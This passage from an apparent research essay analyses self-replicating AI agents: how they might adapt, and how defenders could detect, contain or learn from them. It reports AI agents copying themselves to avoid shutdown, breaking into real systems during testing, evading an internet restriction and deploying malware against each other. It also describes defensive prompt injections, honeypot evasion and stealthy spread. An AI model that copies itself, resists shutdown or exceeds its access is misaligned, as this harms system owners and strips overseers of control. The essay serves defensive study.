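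These models were tiny and mutated blindly, and an agent that can reason isn't limited in the same way. But the result supports the view that the weights are the part of an AI replicator least likely to change on their own. Deliberate retraining is possible but takes a lot of computation. Hintze had a real model with 0.6 billion parameters teach an untrained copy of itself, which took about two days on an H200, a high-end Nvidia processor. On standard tests, the copy recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

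Evolution worked much better when mutation was confined to the part that needed to improve. In another experiment, a lineage that varied its rules for the block game but left its copying program almost untouched found a perfect set of rules in 107 steps. An agent that copies its weights exactly and revises its notes is similar, because its tactics can vary without putting its ability to reproduce at risk.

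### Unfamiliar machines and active defenders

The evidence for change is uneven across the four layers at which a replicator could adapt:

| Layer | Change seen in experiments | What the copies were facing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | none in the Toronto and Anthropic replication tests; blind mutation in Hintze's small models | selection for a simple game, and in one test the removal of exact copies |
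| Scaffold | no measured result; only Help Net Security's report that the Toronto worm rewrote part of its code | a network without defenders |
| Notes | set-up success rose from 45 to 61–84 percent | difficulties in installing a model |
| Reasoning during a run | different attacks on different machines, use of new advisories, installation on eight types of hardware | unfamiliar machines |

Coping with varied targets is easier than responding to a defender. A copy that fails on one machine can try the next, and an error message usually describes the problem accurately. A defender's countermeasure may stop the same method everywhere at once, and the defender can watch what the copies do next and respond again.

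How far the evidence carries over depends on the countermeasure. To a copy looking for a way in, a machine patched yesterday looks the same as one that never had the flaw. Most of the Toronto worm's targets lacked the weakness it had used on the previous one, so it seems safe to expect that such a worm would also look for a second weakness after a patch. It might not find one, since the researchers had made sure that their machines had weaknesses, and a well-maintained machine may have none that the worm could use.

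Filtering is harder to learn from because the copy gets no answer and can't easily tell a filter from a machine that is switched off. Cleaning removes the copy that might have learned something. Another copy would have to notice that the first had gone silent, guess why, and change its behaviour before the defenders reached it too. None of the replication experiments tested this. The chance that a copy gets past a defence, called u in the earlier calculation, could be quite high against patches and very low against cleaning.

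A little evidence suggests that agents respond to opponents. In Pan and colleagues' study, an agent copied itself after discovering a planned shutdown, changing its behaviour because of what people intended to do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, includes a more direct conflict. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, with conflicting orders to move a shared piece of software to a different programming language. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another.

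All three agents ran on the same model, so the conflict shows how differently identical weights can behave when only the instructions differ. It also shows that opposition can push a capable agent into drastic new tactics. But each opponent was another agent with a programming job to finish, not a security team with a captured copy and a signature for detecting others. People outside Anthropic also can't download the model, so a replicator could not carry its weights.

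In a better test, researchers would let a worm spread through half of a closed network, patch the weakness it had used most, begin removing copies, and compare its growth before and after. Repeating the test with the notes erased between generations, and again with the model replaced by a fixed script, would show which layer the worm depended on. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network, without the worm, so that others can evaluate defences.

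### Designs that would stay fixed

An AI replicator could be fixed in the strict sense if its model played no part in how it spread. Conventional code might do all the copying and start the model only after taking over a machine, perhaps to search the owner's files or write threats. Patches and signatures would work against such a worm as they did against WannaCry. The harm could still vary from machine to machine, because the payload could adapt.

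A scaffold that dictates every step would have much the same effect. The model might write the messages while the sequence of actions stayed the same, so a defender who blocked one step would stop every copy.

The model could also be too weak to use what it observes. Saxton gave a model with a billion parameters three rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A replicator that depended on a model like this would probably repeat its mistakes until somebody removed it. The smallest and most numerous devices might therefore host copies that barely change tactics for a time, although Anthropic's projection suggests that models of a given size will keep improving.

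A capable replicator could still change tactics if every copy's memory were erased, because each copy could read an error message and try something else. But each would have to learn from scratch, so the population would keep rediscovering the same solutions, and its tactics would not improve from one generation to the next.

The difficult case for defenders is a replicator that runs ordinary code until something unexpected happens, and only then uses a model. Tom's Hardware mentions this hybrid as plausible, and designers have a reason to prefer it because conventional malware can act within seconds, while a model running on television boxes would need days. Until someone blocked it, the hybrid would behave just like a fixed worm. Even if defenders had watched it spread through a thousand machines in exactly the same way, they would find out whether it could do anything else only after the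 first patch.

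## How defenders could find and stop identical AI copies

The Slammer worm fit in a single packet, whereas a copy of an AI model takes up gigabytes and keeps a processor busy. Defenders therefore have ways to find AI replicators that they never had against worms. Some of these methods work because the copies are identical, and others because the copies are large.

### What every copy has in common

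If a replicator carries its own weights, every full copy holds the same weight file. Defenders can calculate a hash of that file, a short number that in practice no other file shares, and search other machines for a match. They can do the same with the scaffold's code and standing instructions. A scaffold match is better evidence, because thousands of law-abiding users have the same weights if the replicator is built on a public model. Those weights are suspicious mainly on devices that would not normally hold them, such as a television box.

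Only someone with access to a machine's storage can check its files, but network operators can look for transfers of the model. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers expect two signs of a worm: multi-gigabyte model files going to newly infected devices, and traffic between machines that wouldn't ordinarily communicate. A television box downloads gigabytes whenever its owner watches a film, so downloading the model might not stand out. Sending gigabytes to another home would be more unusual, and an infected box must do that to copy the model's weights there. If a model were split across 15 boxes, they would also have to exchange data for every token it produced, so they would be in contact for as long as it ran.

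Computing load is another sign. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each target, according to Guan and colleagues. A data centre manager might notice a graphics processor running all night with no job assigned, but hardly anyone monitors the load on a television box.

The Toronto worm left more specific traces as well. Infected machines sent regular messages through unusual ports, and the worm added login keys automatically and reused stolen passwords across machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could have the model work out how to hide such traces. A fixed replicator couldn't work this out after its release, but its author might have done so beforehand.

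A replicator needs particular graphics processors, a point Rohlf (2024) also stresses in *AI Replication*. This leaves defenders fewer places to search, and cloud companies know which customers rent these processors. If a replicator pays for its machines, a provider that identifies one of its accounts can look for other accounts with the same files and pattern of use, and close them all.

A replicator could avoid the large transfer by using models already on its victims' machines. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, discusses a prototype of this kind from the security company Dreadnode, and hopes the prototype will make people isolate the AI systems on their devices so that malware can't take them over. Such a replicator could run only where it found a suitable model. Its copies might also run on different models, so defenders could no longer rely on them sharing one weight file or one set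 of habits.

### Speed against stealth

Anthropic's researchers believe that a worm has to trade speed for stealth and that this helps defenders. A model with 9 billion parameters, at four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Sending it takes an hour at 10 megabits per second and more than four days at a hundredth of that speed. The slower transfer is harder to notice, but it lets the worm make far fewer copies.

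The epidemic equations allow a comparison of noisy and quiet replication. Suppose a noisy replicator makes one copy a day and defenders find each copy after two days on average. A quiet version makes one copy every ten days, but each copy lasts sixty days. On average, a noisy copy makes two more copies in its lifetime and a quiet one makes six.

| | Noisy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 2 | 6 |
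| Doubling time | 1.4 days | 8.3 days |
| Time from one copy to 10,000 | 18 days | 111 days |
| Share of pool that must be immune | 50% | 83% |

The quiet version is harder to suppress because each copy leaves more descendants before defenders find it. It also gives defenders three more months, so the trade-off helps them only if they notice the outbreak early enough to use that time. Anthropic expects a household-device worm to resemble the quiet version, with "a doubling time of days", according to its report as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

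A fixed replicator can spread only at the speed, or on the schedule of speeds, that its author chose. An adaptive one could spread quickly until defenders reacted and then go quiet.

### Decoys for AI agents

Honeypots, the decoy machines that helped analysts capture worms, can also attract AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) added prompt injections to theirs, which are pieces of text planted to change the behavior of a model that reads them. Conventional attack programs ignore this text, but a language model may follow it and so be detected. Reworr and Volkov also timed each visitor's responses.

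In about three months, their decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attempts. When agents are that rare, false alarms are a serious problem. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attack in 100,000 would have produced about 81 false alarms alongside the 8 potential agents. AI agents have since taken part in documented attacks, so the proportion is probably higher now.

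*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents decoys that can identify an agent even if it doesn't obey planted instructions. One offers login details for other systems but first requires the visitor to write a short record explaining a change. Models differ in how they word and organise such a record, and a program compares the text with samples from known models. Decoys can also identify the harness, for example by delaying a reply to see how long the harness waits or by checking whether it hides passwords from the model.

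The system picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time, and the right harness out of four candidates 92 percent of the time. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

The writing classifier was tested on harnesses or kinds of task it had not seen before, which is a fairly realistic test. But it picks the closest match among known models, so it would misidentify a completely new model as one of them. This matters less with a fixed replicator, because anyone who captures a copy can have it write as many samples as they need. Even then, a match identifies only the visitor's model and harness. Many unrelated attackers may use the same pair, so a match doesn't prove that the visitor belongs to the outbreak.

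Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19 percent without the list. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing decoy web services, therefore lets attacking agents report that they have detected a decoy and leave. If a fixed replicator carried such a list, defenders could read it in a captured copy and build decoys without those clues, and the replicator would keep mistaking the decoys for real systems.

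### Text that stops a model

Some decoys try to stop an agent as well as detect it. Mantis, a system that Pasquini and others introduced in late 2024, plants text that leads an attacking agent to sabotage its own work. They reported that it was more than 95 percent effective against the agents they tested. The same month, Heckel and Weller showed that defensive prompt injections could disrupt attacking agents.

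Those success rates from 2024 are a weak guide to how the same text would affect a model from 2026, because developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues give this as a reason for designing decoys that don't depend on such instructions.

A fixed replicator keeps the same model after release, so defenders with a captured copy can run it thousands of times on an isolated machine and search for text that makes it stop. Having the weights helps because defenders can calculate how each change to the text alters the model's likely answer. TRAP, a method that Pasquini and colleagues describe, identifies a particular model by using a similar search to find a string that makes that model likely to give a chosen answer. Defenders might adapt this search to find text that ends a run. An input that halts one copy may halt them all, much as registering one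 domain stopped every copy of WannaCry that could reach it.

Nobody seems to have tried this against a replicator, and it would be less reliable than the WannaCry domain because a model's output is partly random and each copy would read the text in a different context. The method could still contain an outbreak. Suppose that copies are equally likely to attack a vulnerable machine or a decoy, and that the text halts a copy in a share h of visits to decoys. With V vulnerable machines and D decoys, a copy infects V/(hD) machines on average before it halts. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, even if nobody cleans or patches any machines.

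To cover 10,000 vulnerable machines, defenders would need about 11,100 decoys if the text works 90 percent of the time, or about 33,300 if it works 30 percent of the time. They could realistically run that many for data-centre processors, since one server can imitate many machines, but covering two million television boxes would take millions of decoys.

The method has other limits. If a hybrid replicator runs ordinary code until something blocks it, it wouldn't read the text before then. A frozen-weight replicator could leave notes telling later copies to avoid machines where others had gone silent. Defenders also have to choose the text's instructions carefully. Mantis's active mode leads the agent to compromise the attacker's own machine, but a replicator usually runs on a victim's computer, so striking back would damage that instead.

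Rohlf suggests that developers could build in such a weakness. They might train a model to identify itself, or to lose some of its abilities, when it reads a certain text. He concedes that criminals could remove this feature or use models that never had it. The feature would be more useful against a replicator that began as a legitimate agent acting on its own initiative, because nobody would have removed it first.

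### Closing the ways in

Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI tools to find weaknesses in their own networks before a worm does, and automate checks that a patch is safe to install. They don't think defenders should depend on recognising a worm. Their worm spreads more slowly than Slammer did, which gives defenders more time to respond, though faster hardware and better models will shorten that time.

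They also recommend limiting what an infected machine can reach. A zero-trust network checks the identity and permissions behind every request, including requests from inside the network. Segmentation divides the network so that each machine can contact only a few others. Running less software on each machine leaves fewer flaws to exploit. None of this depends on the copies being identical, so it would also slow a worm that adapts. But these measures require organisations to redesign working networks, and owners of household devices can do little to apply them.

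In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says the way to patch a home router is to "throw it away and buy a new one". The patching rate μ in the epidemic model is therefore about as low as the rate at which people replace their devices.

Anthropic's proposals for households rely less on the owner to act. TechRadar reports that the researchers favour quarantine, based on experience with Mirai. An internet provider would let an infected household visit only approved sites and redirect other browsing to clean-up instructions. This is more forceful than the warnings that some Conficker victims ignored, and it limits the infection while the owner decides what to do. But the household would lose most of its internet access, perhaps because of a television box that nobody knew was infected.

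The researchers also want rules for manufacturers, including automatic updates, longer periods of support and a ban on default passwords, as in the United Kingdom. Such rules reduce the number of new vulnerable devices but do not protect those already in people's homes. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

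### Agents that copy only text files

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, keeps an agent's personality and instructions in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy these files to a rented server in about a second, install the public program there and keep running by using a commercial provider's model. Defenders would have no multi-gigabyte transfer or busy graphics processor to detect, and the server would look like any other that sends requests to an AI model.

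Such agents depend on more outside companies, though, and each can interfere. The hosting company can shut down the server, and the model provider can close the account. Payment companies can cut off the money, unless the agent uses cryptocurrency or free services. If all the copies start each request with the same instructions, the provider can search for those instructions across all its customers. TechRadar mentions replicators that would use stolen login details to run on a commercial provider's models. The victims would eventually see the charges, and changing a password would stop every copy that relied on it.

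Identical copies that can use only one provider are therefore about the easiest AI replicators to suppress. They are harder to stop if they can switch to another provider, or to an open model on a machine that no provider controls. An agent's author could list alternatives in advance, so even a fixed version might survive being cut off the first time. But defenders who had the agent's files could read the list and warn every company on it.

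### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers a much worse situation, in which an AI has spread around the world, threatens the survival of governments or humanity, and can keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

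The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, but the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

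Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. Defenders could disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, operate its 13 central servers. Many networks keep local copies of these addresses, so most lookups would probably still work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Stopping networks from exchanging routes would require control of most of the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States. Physically shutting down the whole internet would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

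An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet. A shutdown would be more useful against an AI that cannot adapt than against one that can, provided that owners could patch their machines before the connection returned. Otherwise the surviving copies would start spreading again.

The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Clark similarly suggests defending agents that act like white blood cells. Vermeer worries that a hunter independent enough to beat an adaptable opponent might escape human control, and that restricting it might leave it too weak to win.

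That dilemma largely disappears when the replicator cannot adapt, because the program that hunts it doesn't need to adapt either. In 2003 the Welchia worm, which had no intelligence, deleted the Blaster worm from infected machines. But Welchia also overloaded many networks, so a simple program isn't necessarily safe, and releasing one means breaking into machines without their owners' permission.

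Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three options but concludes that none is reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better when defenders know where the targets are. Captured copies of a replicator that cannot adapt would help defenders locate the others.

Governments would also want to know who had released it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Investigators can more easily link separate incidents to one outbreak when the copies are identical, but if anyone can download the model, identifying it does little to show who launched it.

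### Clusters that stay hidden

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR argue that shutting down AI agents may be impractical if they run on many hidden clusters of computers. Patches and signatures don't help much if those clusters are made up of rented or privately owned machines that nobody else inspects. METR nevertheless ranks rogue replication below other threats when it decides what to evaluate.

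The objection is serious for fixed replicators too, because much of what a hidden cluster requires has nothing to do with adaptation:

| Task | What it requires | Could a fixed replicator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run on rented machines | money and accounts | yes, until providers close the accounts |
| Stay unnoticed | concealment built in before release | yes, until somebody learns to recognise it |
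| Continue where authorities don't act | weak enforcement | yes |
| Enter machines after owners have patched them | another way in | only if its author included one |
| Open accounts after providers change their checks | a method that passes the new checks | only by luck or advance preparation |
| Evade a signature made from a captured copy | different code or behaviour | no |

Uniformity helps defenders most after they find the first cluster. If all the clusters hide in the same way, investigators who seize one can learn how to look for the rest, whereas adaptive copies could move or change their methods once one of them went silent. But investigators may need a foreign hosting company to search its machines, and the company may refuse. A fixed replicator could then survive for years even though defenders know exactly what it looks like.

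International cooperation can disrupt an operation without ending it. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a large botnet, and made arrests, yet it was spreading again within a year. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, but a fixed replicator left to itself has no such operators. The replicator's hidden clusters could keep running where nobody interfered, but it could replace closed accounts and seized machines only by methods that defenders already knew.

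## Whether a suppressed outbreak would serve as a warning

Suppose a fixed AI replicator infects 40,000 machines in a month and blackmails their owners. Defenders capture a copy, find a signature and patch the flaw, and after a few months only a few hundred copies are still running. Governments and companies might conclude that AI agents can spread between machines, and that they should prepare for a worse outbreak. They might also conclude that defenders already know how to stop such agents.

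The second conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that existing defences would also stop a replicator that adapts. Suppose too that defences that could stop an adaptive replicator would stop a fixed one 95 percent of the time, and that defences that couldn't would still stop a fixed one 90 percent of the time. Seeing existing defences stop a fixed replicator should then raise the official's estimate to about 51 percent. Many people would probably raise theirs much further, because they would hear only that defenders had stopped an AI worm.

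The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. Several worm outbreaks did lead to action, but it took time and was incomplete.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

On November 2, 1988, the Morris worm, a program written by a Cornell graduate student, began copying itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm had four methods of getting into machines, and those methods never changed. It destroyed no files, but it slowed infected machines so badly that many became useless. The press reported 6,000 infected machines. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT, which somebody had then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who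 asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, but the response was chaotic. People who found it didn't know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from repair advice. According to Communications of the ACM, a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

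The worm clearly caused the first reform. Six days after the outbreak, the two scientists who had led the response at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote a memo recommending a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, was formed on November 14, twelve days after the worm's release. Other teams followed, and in 1990 they formed an international forum to share information.

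Reforms that needed several organisations to agree went less well. More than a month after the outbreak, several software vendors still had not supplied patches for the flaws the worm used. GAO recommended that the White House science office set up a group of federal agencies to coordinate internet security. The office did not intend to do so, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. Jack Brock, a GAO director, told a House hearing in July 1989 that many sites had improved their security, but the Los Angeles Times ran an article titled *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. Eleven years later, after the ILOVEYOU virus spread by email, Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told the Senate that the government still needed better ways to issue alerts and coordinate.

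*Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that people still haven't fully learned the lessons of the 1988 worm. One lesson was that a variety of systems gives some protection against a common attack, but the number of standard operating systems has fallen since then.

### Microsoft after Code Red, Nimda and Blaster

On January 15, 2002, six months after Code Red and four months after Nimda, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. His memo, which appears in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), mentioned both the September 11 attacks and "highly publicized computer viruses". Microsoft's later account, *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, names Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU as the attacks that led to it. Christopher Budd, who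 worked on Microsoft's security response team, recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the two worms of 2001 pushed his team "to the breaking point".

The worms weren't the only cause. eWeek's *Gates: Security Over Features* reports that Microsoft had announced a security initiative in spring 2001, before Code Red appeared. Gates also needed customers to trust .NET, the company's new software for web services. Michael Howard, a member of the 2001 initiative, writes in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers reconsider using Microsoft's web server. Some people inside Microsoft already wanted a change, and the worms probably gave them the argument they needed.

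*Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that more than 8,500 engineers responded to the memo by stopping their normal work for two months to look for security flaws. But their work mostly improved unreleased software. Windows XP, which was already on sale, had a built-in firewall that Microsoft left switched off by default, and Blaster spread widely among XP machines in August 2003.

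Three days after Blaster appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Microsoft would start shipping XP with the firewall on. The plan may have been older than the worm. Todd Wanke, who led the work on XP's second service pack, said in an interview in *Programming Windows* that he had discussed the firewall plan in "about June or July 2003", but he also remembered Blaster as having just hit, and both memories can't be right. *XP Service Pack 2* (Newell, 2003) likewise reports that Microsoft's executives changed their plans around the middle of the year. The Slammer worm in January may therefore have started the change, and Blaster may have made it urgent.

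The service pack came out in August 2004, a year after Blaster. Wanke had expected the project to take three months. Some programs stop working when a firewall closes every port, so the engineers had to give users a way to let individual programs through. Sasser arrived while they were working, more than three months before the service pack would switch the firewall on automatically. Microsoft's first advice to customers was to switch on the firewall themselves and install the patch, according to Naraine (2005), in *Sasser*.

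| Outbreak | Reform | Delay | What the reform left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | a permanent emergency response team | 12 days | coordination between federal agencies, faster patches from vendors |
| Code Red and Nimda, July and September 2001 | Gates's memo and a two-month security review | six months and four months | insecure settings on machines already in use |
| Blaster, August 2003 | firewall on by default in Windows XP | 12 months | machines whose owners didn't install the update or later turned the firewall off |

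The last gap occurred in practice. In Microsoft's *Security Improved…then Destroyed* (2005), an engineer complained that PC Magazine had advised readers to turn off XP's firewall and automatic updates to make it start faster.

These cases probably make outbreaks look more effective as warnings than they are, because people remember the ones that led to reforms. Even if ILOVEYOU helped bring about Gates's memo, the memo came twenty months after the outbreak in May 2000. The delays also suggest that organisations acted fastest when they could act alone. DARPA could fund a team without asking anyone, and Gates could redirect his own engineers, but the group of federal agencies that GAO wanted never formed.

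### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because OpenAI launched the agents and they did not copy themselves, the incident provides little evidence about whether defenders could suppress a replicator. It is, however, the best recent evidence of how institutions respond to a visible and contained AI attack.

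The first response was useful. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in intrusions dating back to April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. In one case a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the four incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Each involved a single copy of a model working alone.

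In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation and the test environment should not have had internet access. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Institutions that had drawn their lesson in July would have fixed only the network settings.

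Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, and paused more of its training and testing in September after another agent got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic now supports a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development that outsiders could verify.

Politicians reacted within two months. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries by Republican and Democratic senators. In *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after the company detected the behaviour. Hawley also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence, according to Kapko's *Hawley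 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

At a hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Other senators worried about losing a lead to China and split over whether to slow AI down. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

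Binding rules have come more slowly. The heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Other proposals would require independent audits before a model's release, or make developers liable for harm. Trump can veto any of them until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

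Democrats disagree among themselves too. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their own work. The White House science office also declined to set up a coordinating body after the Morris worm, though possibly for different reasons.

It is hard to tell how much of this activity the July attack caused. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined worries about rogue agents with worries about new data centres. In early December, much of the pressure on Congress came from hearings about Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of advanced chips to China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running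 list of the inquiries that lawmakers have promised. On December 1, its four most recent entries concerned Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia (twice) and government surveillance. That is a tiny sample, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 3, 2027, but it suggests that attention had shifted away from the attack in under five months.

### Why an early outbreak might help

The argument for welcoming an early warning is that institutions respond more to shocks than to forecasts. The essay *Warning shots* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but they remained complacent until the launch, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Similarly, Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic have all published their experiments on AI replicators, but few people outside the field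 have changed their plans because of them.

A second essay titled *Warning shots* argues that the public would care about the danger if it were paying attention, so less harmful events like the Hugging Face attack can also help by drawing attention to it. A fixed replicator would draw more attention than a test that went wrong, because it would affect thousands of people outside AI research.

An outbreak also gives defenders practice. Microsoft wrote an incident response plan after Slammer, revised it after Blaster, and drilled its staff. Its *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005) gives recovery times of 38 days for Blaster and 5 for Sasser. Microsoft was judging itself and didn't define recovery. The term can't mean that the worm was gone, since Blaster was still infecting machines two years later. Even so, a fall that large probably reflects some real improvement.

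All this assumes that a weak replicator comes first, which might not happen. The Toronto worm already varied its attacks, so someone releasing a replicator today wouldn't need to choose one with fixed attacks. Reforms would also have to come quickly. Palisade's tests showed large improvements between models released only months apart, so a reform that took a year, as the Windows firewall did, would have to work against replicators built on much better models than the one used in the original outbreak.

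### What an easy victory might teach

A shock might not produce a sensible response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the hope for one "a fantasy" and expects a reaction more like the one to COVID. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. People could easily misread an outbreak of a replicator that cannot adapt. The essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* looks for events in which an AI is both impressively capable and clearly misaligned, meaning it acts against what its makers intended. A replicator that a patch could stop wouldn't seem impressively capable. If criminals had released it on purpose, it would also be doing what they wanted, and people could reasonably treat it as a crime problem.

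Success could also make people careless. A comment on the essay about the cavalry myth describes the "normalization of deviance", in which people learn to ignore near-misses because nothing terrible follows. The history of worms supports this only in part. A year after Sasser, Microsoft took some credit for the absence of new worms, while independent analysts told Naraine that one quiet year proved nothing. Jose Nazario, a security engineer who was still tracking Blaster in 2005, told eWeek that the worm had "slipped our minds". But the defences Blaster had led to stayed in place. Microsoft kept its new methods, and the use of automatic updates kept growing.

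After a suppressed outbreak, narrow preparation is a better-supported worry than carelessness. Sasser spread in much the same way as Blaster, so the drop from 38 days to 5 measures how well Microsoft handled a second outbreak of the same kind. Anthropic similarly admits that its pre-release tests, which now cover the incidents of 2026, did not anticipate them, and it thinks other gaps are likely. After an outbreak of a fixed AI replicator, defenders would most obviously spend money on faster signatures, which would be much less useful against a replicator that changes tactics after the first patch.

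Attackers learn from outbreaks too. Marc Maiffret, a co-founder of the security company eEye, told Naraine that big worms were bad for criminals because they frightened people into patching, and he predicted that there would be fewer big worms. If he was right, a quiet year might only mean that attackers had become more discreet. The author of the next AI replicator could learn the same lesson and design it to spread slowly.

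A captured copy is also useful to attackers, as the altered versions of WannaCry showed. Defenders need to share copies and repairs widely, but publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is. GAO described this dilemma in 1989. Berkeley's programmers had released a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October 1988, and in the next two months intruders used that flaw to enter machines at two research sites, one of which was waiting for its vendor's patch. With an AI agent, publishing an analysis of why it failed could show attackers which part to replace.

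If people believe a small outbreak would be useful, somebody might release one deliberately. According to CERIAS, some people defended the Morris worm's creator by saying he was demonstrating security problems, and people who wrote malicious software made the same excuse for decades afterwards.

### Signs to look for afterwards

Hearings and statements would be weak evidence that institutions had heeded the warning, since the attack on Hugging Face led to plenty of both within ten weeks. Better evidence would be a response team for AI replicators that still had its staff and budget three years later, as the Carnegie Mellon team did. Changes that protect people without their having to do anything would be stronger evidence still, such as secure default settings on household devices or standing agreements between cloud providers to close a replicator's accounts. These changes would also need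 to be made within months, before much more capable models became available for download.

If the outbreak had mainly reassured people, officials would cite its suppression as a reason not to regulate, companies would spend most of their new security money on recognising the copies they had already seen, and training exercises would replay the original outbreak. Edited versions of captured copies would be another bad sign, especially if they got past defences that had stopped the original.

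An exercise could test whether a real outbreak makes defenders better at containing replicators in general or only the one they faced. Before any outbreak, a team plays a replicator on a closed network and changes its tactics as soon as defenders patch the first flaw, and the organisers record how long the defenders take to contain it. A year after a real outbreak of a replicator that cannot adapt, they repeat the exercise with tactics the defenders haven't seen, and also replay the real outbreak. If the defenders are faster only in the replay, they have improved against that replicator but not against one that adapts.

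## Whether replication alone should count as a danger threshold

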